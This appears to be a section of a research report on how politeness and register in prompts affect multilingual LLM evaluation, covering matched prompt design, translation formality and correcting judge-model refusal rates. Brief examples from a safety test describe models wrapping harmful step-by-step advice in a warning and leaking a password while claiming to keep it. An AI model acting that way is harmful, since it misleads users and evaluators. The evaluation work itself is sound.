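1. Native speakers listed words with both a literal and a slang meaning in English, Hebrew and Russian. The researchers then gathered about 8,600 sentences containing them, such as "there was a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire".
2. For each of 131,072 features, they calculated how much more often it was active on the slang uses:

   Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

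3. They took the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language and kept those on all three lists.

At layer 20, one of the network's deeper layers, ten features were on the lists for all three languages, 30 were on two lists and 210 were on only one. At layer 9, nine were on all three. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The overlap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, though most of the features associated with slang were specific to one language. One shared feature was active on 41% of slang tokens and 1% of literal ones in English, 43% and 1% in Russian, and 13% and 0.3% in Hebrew.

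Kialy and colleagues then averaged the directions of the ten layer-20 features into a single vector *v* and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state *h* at every token it generated:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α steers the model toward informal text, and a negative α toward formal text. The model completed 20 openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was…", in nine languages, and GPT-4o mini rated the formality of the completions from 0 to 1.

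Strengthening the features made the text less formal in all nine languages. The correlation between feature strength (α) and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in English, Japanese and Russian. In the six languages not used to find the features (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic), average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, with most of the change on the informal side. The model also used local slang, such as Russian *bomba* ("a blast"), rather than just translating English expressions. At a formal setting, it continued "Yo, that party was…" with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people".

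Vectors made from ten random features barely changed formality in English and German, the two languages tested, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect. The formality ratings are less certain in some languages. GPT-4o mini's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.8 in English and German, but at 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked the other five languages. About 10% of the completions also switched language, mostly to English.

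The experiment is good evidence that this model uses some of the same features to write informally in different languages, but it is weaker evidence about politeness. Slang words like "fire" and "bomb" often express praise, so the features may partly represent enthusiasm. The researchers acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in emotion and topic as well as register. A single formality score also cannot show whether the Japanese completions changed from *desu* to *da* or only used more slang.

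How a prompt's register affects the answer is still an open question. The features become active when the model reads slang, so the model distinguishes slang from literal uses in its input. But Kialy and colleagues changed the features only while the model was writing, and they did not measure accuracy, length or refusals. A direct test would suppress the features only while the model reads a casual prompt, then check whether its answer becomes more like its answer to a formal version.

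### What register suggests about the speaker

Japanese and Korean politeness forms can suggest the speaker's gender. Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, tested models that fill in missing words, using the ten most downloaded ones that met their criteria in each language. They used sentences such as "[blank] said '(I) will study'", changed the politeness of the verbs, and compared the probabilities of the two pronouns:

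log P(she) − log P(he)

On average, "he" was more likely at every politeness level. Its advantage was smallest when the quoted speaker used ordinary polite forms (Japanese *-masu* or Korean *-yo*) and larger with formal or rude speech. This matches a stereotype in both societies that women speak more politely.

The advantage of "he" was largest with forms that honour the person who acts. Speakers do not normally use these forms about themselves, so "I will study" is an odd reading of those sentences. This problem does not affect the contrast between ordinary polite speech and rude speech. The models also only predicted a pronoun, and the study did not test whether a chatbot gives different advice to a user who writes with *-masu*.

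A small model also seems able to make the reverse inference, from a relationship to the right register. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, gave a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters neutrally worded descriptions of social situations. A simple classifier predicted with 96% accuracy, from the model's internal state, whether the situation called for honorifics. The model's preferred continuation changed with the situation in 93% of 56 items. These results do not show that the model would infer the relationship from an honorific in a prompt.

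Models can also use hints about a user's identity. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models inferred demographic traits from stereotypical cues, and for some groups these inferences persisted even when the user stated a different identity. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found an internal signal that tracked how such cues changed recommendations. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

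But wording can also change an answer without a detectable guess about the speaker. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, rewrote requests for medical, legal and salary advice in African American English. They asked three models for advice and, separately, to guess the user's race. OLMo 2 7B never guessed from the dialect that the user was Black, yet its advice differed the most of the three between dialect and standard English. Across all the types of cue tested, the prompt's reading difficulty predicted the answers of every model, including GPT-5.2, on every task. A model's stated guess may not reveal everything it represents internally, but these results make it risky to attribute a register effect to the user's apparent identity.

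To test the speaker explanation, an evaluator could include the same description of the user in a polite prompt and a casual one. If the register effect comes from the model's inferences about the user, adding the description should reduce the effect. Some inferences persist despite such descriptions, so a stronger test would also remove the model's internal signal for them, as Yan and colleagues did.

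### Reactions learned in fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune base models to follow instructions, often by rewarding replies that people prefer. This could teach a model to answer courteous users warmly or to refuse when insulted. The best evidence for this is that insults sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama 2 but affected its base model much less.

Fine-tuning may often strengthen or weaken reactions that the base model already has. In the study by Ersoy and colleagues, models that had not been fine-tuned as assistants still followed the prompt's register in many cases. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured how closely models match a conversation partner's style. On its measure of the kinds of words used, where higher scores mean a closer match, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.57, the fine-tuned version 0.53 and human replies 0.54. Fine-tuning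 seems to have reduced style matching here, though style matching is a different outcome from accuracy.

Fine-tuning can also amplify a model's reaction to a prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the parts of a fine-tuned model and its base model that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. The ten strongest parts in the fine-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same parts in the base model. Fine-tuning could amplify reactions to politeness in a similar way, but the experiment did not vary politeness.

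Researchers can give the same polite and casual prompts to a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the register effect appears only in the fine-tuned version, training as an assistant probably caused it. The comparison needs some care because a base model has no built-in convention that "you" means the model. Scoring the probability of each answer option would avoid counting the base model's rambling or the assistant's refusals as wrong answers.

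### Extra words and blurred instructions

Extra text can change accuracy even when it means nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* added filler such as dots or numbers between a question and the space for its answer:

| Model | Systems of equations solved without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler placed before the question, where most polite prefixes go, did not help on these tasks. But in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), repeating "he" 55 times between the system prompt and the question improved performance, so the effect of position may depend on the task or model. The type of filler also matters. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but large losses for most models with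 more than 64 special padding tokens.

These additions are much longer than "please", so they are more relevant to long prefixes of flattery or apology than to ordinary courtesy. Length can also mislead researchers who study a model's internals. In Braun's study, a classifier seemed to detect with 95% accuracy when a situation called for an indirect refusal. After an adjustment for length, however, the model's preferred reply changed with the situation in only 43% of items. Braun concluded that the test items had confounded politeness with length.

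Mehta and colleagues describe a more specific proposal by Zarra and Chiheb, who suggest that polite words shift a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others. In their test, polite prompts raised a measure of linguistic sophistication by 14.1%. They tested only DistilGPT2, a 2019 model with 82 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

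Comparing a polite prompt with a neutral one of the same length can separate the effect of courtesy from that of length. "Could you please answer the question below?" and "Below is the question you should answer" both have seven words. If both change the score by the same amount compared with the bare question, courtesy is probably not the cause. Longer prompts need closer matching. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of emotional stories with neutral counterparts, keeps the characters, setting, sentence structure and approximate length the same within each pair.

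Polite wording can make an instruction less direct, and testing that effect requires a different comparison. "Please answer the question below" and "Can you answer the question below?" are both courteous, but only the second turns the command into a question. In French, *explique ta réponse* and the more polite *expliquez votre réponse* both mean "explain your answer". Both are commands with the same number of words, so if the polite version gets a different score, a longer prompt or a less direct instruction is unlikely to be the cause. The model may still split the two versions into different numbers of tokens.

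## Choosing a register and writing prompts that differ in nothing else

Before anyone translates a test, the evaluator has to choose a register for the translated prompts. The best choice depends on how the scores will be used.

| Register of the prompts | Question it helps to answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The one most users of the language write in | How well does the model serve these users? | Needs data on how people write |
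| The one exams in the language use | How does the model compare with people who sat the exam? | Few people write to a chatbot this way |
| Several | Does register change the score, and could it explain a language gap? | More prompts to write, check and run |

If the Korean prompts imitate Korean users, the English prompts should imitate their users too, and English speakers may well type bare commands. A system prompt should sound like one a developer would write, even if users write differently.

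An evaluator who can run the whole test in only one register can still estimate the effect of register by translating a sample of the items into a second one.

### Finding out how users write

No one appears to have published a count of how many Korean or German users write to chatbots at each level of politeness. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* sorts users by courtesy, which is different from the choice between *du* and *Sie*. A company's own logs are usually the best source. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat, though people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical users.

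Native speakers can label a random sample of opening messages by the forms they contain. For a share *p* measured on *n* messages, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 messages, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, which is enough to find the most common register. The labels need a category for messages that show no level, such as a few keywords or a pasted error message. An evaluator who tests several registers can use the resulting shares as usage weights to calculate one average score.

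The output of a translation system is no substitute for this count. It shows which forms the system prefers, and people may write differently.

### A test for "the same content"

Matched variants ask for the same thing and differ only in register. To check a pair, compare five things:

- Facts: does either version add information about the topic, the writer or the reader?
- Request: do both ask for the same task, equally specifically?
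- Answer format: do both allow the same kind and length of reply?
- Certainty: does the writer sound equally sure in both?
- Speaker role: does either version give the writer or reader a job, an age or an expertise that the other leaves out?

The roles in the two prompts can never match completely, because *du* and *Sie* imply different relationships. But a writer can change the pronoun without also making the reader a professor.

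A quick check for a change in content is to imagine a complete reply to one version of the prompt and change only the reply's politeness forms. If the result isn't also a complete reply to the other version, the content has changed.

Some definitions of formality make this test impossible to pass. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes hedges such as "it appears that" in its definition of formal English. Its formal version of "I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird" begins "It appears that an unexpected event occurred". The casual writer is sure that something weird happened, while the formal writer is less sure. These sentences would therefore be poor matched variants, although they suit the paper's purpose of teaching models to change style.

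### One question in Korean, German and English

Suppose the English item is "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? Answer yes or no and give one reason." These versions pass the test:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| English, bare | Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? Answer yes or no and give one reason. |
| English, polite | Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? Please answer yes or no and give one reason. |
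| German, familiar | Kocht Wasser auf einem hohen Berg bei niedrigerer Temperatur? Antworte mit Ja oder Nein und nenne einen Grund. |
| German, polite | Kocht Wasser auf einem hohen Berg bei niedrigerer Temperatur? Antworten Sie mit Ja oder Nein und nennen Sie einen Grund. |
| Korean, *hay* | 높은 산에서는 물이 더 낮은 온도에서 끓어? '예'나 '아니요'로 답하고 이유를 하나 써 줘. (*… kkulhe? … sse cwe.*) |
| Korean, *hayyo* | 높은 산에서는 물이 더 낮은 온도에서 끓어요? '예'나 '아니요'로 답하고 이유를 하나 써 주세요. (*… kkulheyo? … sse cwuseyyo.*) |
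| Korean, *hapsyo* | 높은 산에서는 물이 더 낮은 온도에서 끓습니까? '예'나 '아니요'로 답하고 이유를 하나 써 주십시오. (*… kkulhsupnikka? … sse cwusipsio.*) |

All three Korean versions ask for a favour (*sse cwu-*, "write for me"). Using the bare command *sse* ("write") in the casual version and *sse cwuseyyo* in the polite one would change the kind of request along with the speech level. The two politer versions also contain the honorific suffix *-si-*. Adding a version with *sse cweyo*, which has the polite ending without *-si-*, would help show whether the ending or the suffix affects the answer.

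The Korean answer words also vary with register. *Yey* and *aniyo* are polite words for "yes" and "no", while friends would say *ung* and *ani*. If each version of the prompt used the matching pair, the answer format would change with the register. Using *yey* and *aniyo* as fixed labels in every version, as on a printed form, is safer.

The next table shows some ways to spoil the pair.

| Faulty version | What else changed |
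|---|---|
| I may be wrong, but doesn't water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? | Certainty: the writer states a belief and hints at the answer |
| Professor, does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? | Speaker role: the reader is now an expert |
| Even you should know this: does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? | Facts: an insult, and a claim that the question is easy |
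| Could you tell me something about how water boils on mountains? | Request and format: there is no yes-or-no question and no limit of one reason |
| German *antwortet* instead of *antworte* | Speaker role: several readers instead of one |

Some of these versions are worth testing, but in a separate comparison. An evaluator studying sycophancy, for example, may well want prompts that include "I may be wrong, but".

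### Controls for length and wording

Length is a bigger problem in English than in languages with grammatical politeness. Yu and colleagues built sentences at three levels, and the informal ones average 9.9 words while the formal ones average 13.8. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat, 2022) describes a set of paired translations that differ only in grammatical formality. In German, Spanish and Hindi, the formal and informal versions are almost exactly the same length, and in Japanese the formal ones are about 5% longer.

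A length-matched control adds neutral words to the shorter version. "Now answer yes or no" is as long as "Please answer yes or no". The polite German version above contains *Sie* twice, which makes it two words longer than the familiar one. Adding *nun* ("now") and *dann* ("then") to the familiar version makes up the difference:

> Antworte nun mit Ja oder Nein und nenne dann einen Grund.

If the plain and padded familiar versions score the same, the extra words probably don't explain a difference between *du* and *Sie*. Counting tokens for each model allows a closer match in length.

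Each level also needs several templates. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) used a language model to write ten informal versions of each base prompt, at two levels of informality, and discarded unlikely ones by hand. In its example, "Translate from de to en" becomes "translate de - en". Someone checking this version would need to decide whether the reader can still tell which language to translate into.

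It helps to write every template at every level. A second German template could be *Schreibe Ja oder Nein und dazu einen Grund* ("Write yes or no and a reason for it"), with *Schreiben Sie* in the polite version. Comparing *du* and *Sie* within each template then estimates the register effect, and comparing templates at the same level shows how much ordinary rewording matters. Five templates per level is a reasonable start, because one odd wording then shifts the average by only a fifth of its own effect.

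### How translation systems choose between *tu* and *vous*

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, measured which forms Google's Gemma 3 27B uses when nobody specifies a formality level. Rippeth and colleagues did the same for earlier systems, both separate models for each language pair and the multilingual model mBART. The table gives the share of translations with formal markers, counting only those with recognisable markers of one level.

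| System and type of text | German | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, online chat | 11% | 3% | 68% | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, call centre | 78% | 56% | 95% | 70% | 29% |
| Separate models, chat and telephone | 54% | 38% | 99% | 23% | 5% |
| mBART, chat and telephone | 84% | 68% | 94% | 93% | – |

On the same Japanese sentences, one of the older systems used formal markers 23% of the time and the other 93%. Two laboratories that translate the same test with different software could therefore test different registers. Topic also affects register. If a benchmark mixes customer-service questions with small talk, Gemma 3 will probably use *Sie* in many of the German service questions and *du* in most of the small talk, so a difference in results between topics could come partly from register.

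Translation systems can also mix politeness levels within one prompt. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, translated 2,000 pairs of neighbouring film-subtitle sentences into Russian, one sentence at a time. In 140 pairs, both translations were good on their own but clashed when read together. The paper's percentages imply that about 35 of these clashes came from switching between *ty* and *vy*. In one example, a character says "since you returned" with *vy* and then "tell me" with the familiar *skazhi*. A prompt whose question and template are translated separately could have the same fault.

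### Requesting a particular form

Evaluators can ask for a level of formality, and the wording of the request matters. Merx and colleagues compared several ways of asking Gemma 3 for formal and informal translations in eight languages. They calculated how often the translations with recognisable markers had the requested level. Guessing would give 50%.

A short instruction such as "Use formal register" succeeded 95% of the time. A longer brief that also described the audience and topic did about as well in Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but succeeded only 79% of the time in French and Japanese and 71% in Hindi.

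A prompt that describes a situation without naming a formality level produces different levels of formality in different languages. Merx and colleagues described a public discussion forum where two people have just met, expecting this to elicit formal language. The share of formal translations was 7% in German, 2% in Spanish, 72% in Japanese and 90% in Hindi. They attribute the differences to local customs, since strangers online often use the familiar form in German and Spanish.

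An evaluator who wants prompts suited to the same social situation may prefer to describe that situation and then check which forms the prompts use. For comparing *du* with *Sie*, naming the pronoun is better. Examples can also help. Garcia, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* that showing a model five translations in the desired register generally kept its output in that register.

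Indirect tricks are less reliable. Garcia and Firat (2022), in *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, put "Your majesty:" in front of 100 English news sentences containing "you" and sent them to Google Translate. They subtracted the number of informal translations from the number of formal ones:

| | French | Spanish | German | Telugu | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | −6 | −34 | 40 | 93 | 23 |
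| "Your majesty:" | 11 | 89 | 74 | 99 | 59 |

The translations became more formal in every language, but the system changed more than pronouns. In the published Spanish example, *sacaste* ("you took out") became *obtuvo* ("you obtained"), which changes the choice of verb as well as the form of address.

### Checking and switching forms automatically

With thousands of prompts, a program can find most of the wrong forms by using rules to check pronouns and verbs. Rippeth and colleagues used similar rules to sort translations. The last column lists cases that the rules would miss or get wrong.

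| Language | Formal if it contains | Informal if it contains | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Sie*, or a second-person plural form | Another second-person form | *Ihr* addresses several friends but counts as formal. At the start of a sentence, *Sie* can mean "she" or "they". |
| Spanish | A second-person form tagged as polite | A second-person singular form not tagged as polite | *¿Cuándo nació?* can mean "When were you born?" or "When was she born?" |
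| Italian | *Lei* or *voi* | *Tu* | Speakers often leave the pronoun out. *Lei* also means "she". |
| Russian | *Vy* | *Ty* | Commands often have no pronoun, and *vy* also addresses several people. |

The rules were meant to sort sentences accurately when they apply and to leave some unsorted. In Korean, a program can identify the politer levels by the sentence endings *-yo*, *-pnikka* and *-sipsio*. A person would still need to check fragments and quoted speech.

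Another method is to look for known phrases. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024) describes CoCoA-MT, a collection that pairs English sentences with formal and informal translations in eight languages and marks the phrases that make each translation formal or informal. It does not cover Korean. An evaluator can use the same method by marking the words that should change in each new pair of prompts.

The phrase method also has gaps. When Merx and colleagues used it on translations made from described situations, it could score 81% of the Dutch sentences but only 39% of the Japanese ones. Rippeth and colleagues found that it missed the correct Japanese word *omoshiroi* ("interesting") because the translation system had written it in a different script from the reference. Reports of a high score for formality control should therefore always include the share of sentences that the method could score.

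Changing the formality level of a finished prompt is harder than identifying it. Replacing *Sie* with *du* in *Erklären Sie Ihre Antwort* ("Explain your answer") produces *Erklären du Ihre Antwort*, which has the wrong verb form and the wrong word for "your". The correct version is *Erkläre deine Antwort*. When systems translated English into formal Italian, they almost always made "you" plural, which changes who is being addressed.

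Language models produce more grammatical rewrites but change the meaning more. Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 nano to rewrite sentences at another level of formality, and three people judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Even the best version did so in only 85% of the rewrites they judged. In one failure, "good god how old are you" became "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question", which is no longer a question.

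Requests for a tone can also add content. When Merx and colleagues asked for a casual, sarcastic message between friends, "I am glad that you agree" became *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, which adds that the friend has agreed "in the end". That may suit a message between friends, but in a matched pair the prompts would then differ in content as well as register. When Voita and colleagues switched Russian sentences between *ty* and *vy*, they had people correct the results after every automatic step, and test prompts need the same checking.

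### Ratings by native speakers

Automatic quality scores can't replace people for checking register. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that these scores correlate fairly well with human judgement overall but capture problems of register poorly, and that such problems are much more obvious in translations out of English. In experiments by Merx and colleagues, instructions about audience and tone lowered two standard automatic scores but raised a judge model's ratings of the translations.

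Native speakers should give separate ratings for three properties:

| Property | Material shown | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | One prompt at a time, in random order | To whom could you send this: a close friend, a stranger of your age, a senior official? |
| Naturalness | One prompt at a time | How likely is someone to type this to a chatbot? |
| Sameness of meaning | Both versions together | Apart from politeness, do these ask for exactly the same thing? If not, what differs? |

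A combined rating for meaning and suitability would hide useful information. Merx and colleagues asked one native speaker of each of five languages to rate 160 translations separately for meaning and for how well they suited their purpose. The two scores were usually close, but they differed by more than 20 points out of 100 for 12% of translations, and for 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation scored 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, and the rater commented, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

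The instructions that raters see can also change their ratings. When the judge model saw the instruction to the translator, its average rating for meaning in French rose from 95.0 for translations made without instructions to 97.4 for those made with them. When it could not see the instruction, the rating fell from 98.7 to 96.3, apparently because the model treated some deliberate changes of tone as mistakes. Human raters may do the same, so the question about meaning should include a note that the difference in politeness is intended.

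One rater per language is too few, because people disagree about register more than about grammar. For Tulu, a language of southern India, *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) reports rater agreement of 0.81 on grammar and 0.59 on register, where 1 is perfect. Kialy and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 between people who rate formality. If raters disagree about a prompt's register, rewriting the prompt is better than trusting their average rating. Using raters of different ages and regions would also show whether a form such as Korean *hao* means the same to everyone.

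### Why level 3 differs from one language to another

Numbered politeness levels only rank prompts within one language. A prompt that Korean speakers rank third out of five isn't necessarily as polite as one that German speakers rank third out of five. The distances between neighbouring levels can also differ, as the questionnaires of Yin and colleagues showed for English and Japanese.

Labels such as "formal" are also imprecise. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o apply a stricter definition to 1,000 sentences labelled "formal" in GYAFC, a widely used English collection, and only 98 counted as formal. The writers had been improving informal sentences, so the label often means "less informal than before". A translator asked for "the formal version" might similarly choose anything from ordinary politeness to the language of a court.

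Defining register levels by situation makes them easier to interpret but doesn't make them equivalent across languages. A forum message to a stranger may use the informal *du* in German and the polite *-masu* in Japanese, and both may be ordinary. Evaluators should therefore report the actual forms (*du*, *hayyo*, *-masu*), say which is ordinary for the intended users, and measure register effects within each language before comparing those effects across languages.

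### What survey translators already do

People who translate exams and questionnaires have long faced a similar problem. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Five concern developing the test, and the others cover preconditions, confirmation, administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. An evaluator who checks only the translated sentences has therefore done a small part of the work.

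The European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, has a more detailed procedure. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) describes five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pre-testing and documentation. At least two translators work on each questionnaire, usually each translating the whole of it independently. They then compare their versions with a reviewer, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. Independent versions would be especially useful for register, because a gap in the instructions would show up when two translators chose different levels of formality.

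Dorer considers this team approach better than back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English for comparison. Another reason to prefer the team approach is that back-translation would hide the difference between *du* and *Sie*, since both become "you" in English.

The survey's advice on forms of address is incomplete. Dorer warns that "you" can mean one person, several people or people in general, and tells translators to work out which one a question intends, but this discussion does not mention familiar and polite forms. The survey's rule for grammatical gender would work for them. Under this rule, national teams should follow the convention best accepted in their country and keep to it throughout the questionnaire. This would suit a test in the register that users prefer, but a test of several registers would need a separate convention for each version.

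Translators should also preserve the question's content. They should keep phrases that limit an answer, such as "on an average weekday", and should not add examples. One country added a long list of income sources to a question about household income, which could have led people there to count money that people elsewhere forgot. Translators should even keep weaknesses in the original question, because correcting them in one language would make the results harder to compare.

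### An instruction sheet for translators

This sheet is for a German test in the familiar form. A Korean version could specify the *hayyo* level in item 2, require *-cwuseyyo* at the end of requests, and have translators omit "you" rather than use *tangsin*. The joint test's rules for names, numerals and code can go in item 7.

1. The writer is an adult typing to a chatbot. Use words that people would type, and avoid the style of an official letter.
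2. Address the reader as *du*, in the singular, in every question and template. Do not use *Sie*, *ihr* or commands without an addressee, such as *Antwort erklären*.
3. If a sentence addresses nobody, leave it that way. Do not add *du* to show the level.
4. Keep commands as commands and questions as questions. Do not add "please", greetings, apologies, thanks or titles.
5. Keep every word that limits the answer or shows doubt, such as "about", "usually", "one reason" or "I think". Do not add any.
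6. Do not add examples or correct the question. If it seems wrong or ambiguous, write a note.
7. Copy the answer labels from the attached list. Leave names, numerals, code and file paths unchanged.
8. Translate the question and its template together. If you start from a machine translation, check every pronoun, verb ending and word for "your".
9. For the *Sie* version, start from your finished *du* version and change only what grammar requires. Mark each change.
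10. Read both versions aloud. If one sounds unnatural, mark it and suggest a replacement for both.
11. Do not compare your work with the other translator's before the review meeting. Afterwards, record what the team changed and why.

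## Scoring replies that are polite in different ways

Differences in how politely a model replies can create false differences in its scores. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests, whether they are casual or formal. When it refuses, it answers casual requests with "No, I can't help with that" and formal ones with two sentences of explanation before it declines. If a judge model recognises 90% of the blunt refusals and 60% of the tactful ones, the measured refusal rates will be 45% for casual requests and 30% for formal ones, a false register effect of 15 percentage points.

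The same error can hide a real difference. If the model had refused 75% of the formal requests, the judge's labels would have given a refusal rate of 45% for both registers. The error can also create a false difference between two languages, or hide a real one, if refusals are usually blunter in one language than in the other.

### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

Vij and colleagues report that the judge model and the human annotators in the joint test disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages:

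| Language | Disagreement | What the language team reported about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | It missed many refusals. |
| Telugu | 15.0% | It accepted step-by-step harmful advice that ended with a note on ethics. |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | It disagreed with people about safety more often than in English, but less often about refusals. |
| Farsi | 8.9% | It missed refusals that did not come first in the reply. |
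| French | 8.3% | It agreed with people on 97% of acceptability labels and had more trouble with refusals. |
| Korean | 6.7% | Replies without an explicit "I can't" were hard to label, and human reviewers disagreed about them too. |

The languages' ranking doesn't match how elaborately they mark politeness, since Korean has the lowest rate of the six. The rates are also hard to compare because the teams used different annotators and prompts.

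The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted these replies, again because their tone hid what they did. In a French example, the model declined to reveal the password, "Delta012", but reminded the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge marked the secret as kept.

The Farsi errors are closer to the problem in the opening example. The judge often missed even explicit refusals when they came in the middle of a reply. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, so a judge that relies on the start of a reply will miss many of them.

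In Swahili, the judge counted far more refusals than the annotators did, but it also missed one that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). A judge's refusal rate may therefore be too low in one language and too high in another.

### The Japanese refusals

The Japanese team published full counts for one set of 400 prompts, which it gave to both models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
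| Refusals according to people | 152 (38%) | 224 (56%) |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 (16.75%) | 150 (37.5%) |
| Refusals the judge missed | 85 | 74 |
| False alarms (other replies labelled as refusals) | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable replies according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies according to the judge | 41 | 11 |

The judge missed more than half of Model 1's refusals and a third of Model 2's. It also accepted about half of the Model 1 replies that people found unacceptable, and nearly two-thirds of those from Model 2. This shrank the difference in acceptability between the models from 12.75 points to 7.5.

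Indirect phrasing in Japanese probably doesn't explain every missed refusal, because most of the replies in this part of the test were in English. The published counts don't separate the replies by language, so they don't show whether the judge did worse on the Japanese ones. The judge may have used a narrower definition of refusal than the annotators, which would also produce many misses and no false alarms.

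The annotators could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each reply. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, so the true number of errors could be higher. It also makes the absence of false alarms in 800 replies especially hard to interpret.

### Correcting the judge's rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct its overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two properties of the judge:

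- Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals.
- Specificity is the share of other replies that the judge correctly labels as something else.

The judge's refusal rate combines the refusals it catches with its false alarms:

judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

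For Model 1, sensitivity is 67/152, or about 0.44, and specificity is 248/248, or 1:

corrected rate = (0.1675 + 1 − 1) / (0.441 + 1 − 1) ≈ 0.38

For Model 2, sensitivity is 150/224, or about 0.67, and the corrected rate is 0.375/0.67, or 56%.

Both results must match the human rates because the sensitivity and the judge's rate come from the same replies. The formula is useful when people label only a sample, called the calibration set, and the judge labels the rest. If the judge finds refusals in 20% of 1,000 new Japanese replies from Model 1, the corrected rate is 0.20/0.441, or about 45%.

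That estimate is much less precise than the 1,000 replies suggest. The formula that Lee and colleagues give for the variance includes the uncertainty in the calibration set:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*m₀* + θ² *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*m₁*] / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)²

*p* is the share of *n* new replies that the judge marks as refusals, and θ is the corrected rate. *q₁* and *q₀* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m₁* refusals and *m₀* other replies labelled by people. In this example, the 95% margin for θ is about ±10 points. The uncorrected 20% has a margin of only ±2.5 points, but it is biased by the judge's errors.

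The 400 human labels alone would give an estimated refusal rate of 38% for Model 1, plus or minus about 5 points. With a judge this weak, an evaluator who can label 400 randomly chosen replies does better to report only those labels. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of replies, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested improved on using the same labels for human evaluation alone. A judge did meet their condition for improving on it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

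### Why one calibration is not enough

The correction assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set and the test. Lee and colleagues note that length and style may also influence a judge, and register is part of style. Calibrating on formal replies may therefore give wrong results for casual ones.

Correcting one model's rate with another model's sensitivity can produce a large error. In the Japanese counts, correcting Model 2's rate with Model 1's sensitivity gives 0.375/0.441, or 85%, while people found 56%. Correcting Model 1's rate with Model 2's sensitivity gives 25% instead of 38%.

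Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing a calibration can even reverse a comparison. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
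| Correction with one shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with a calibration for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with a calibration for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

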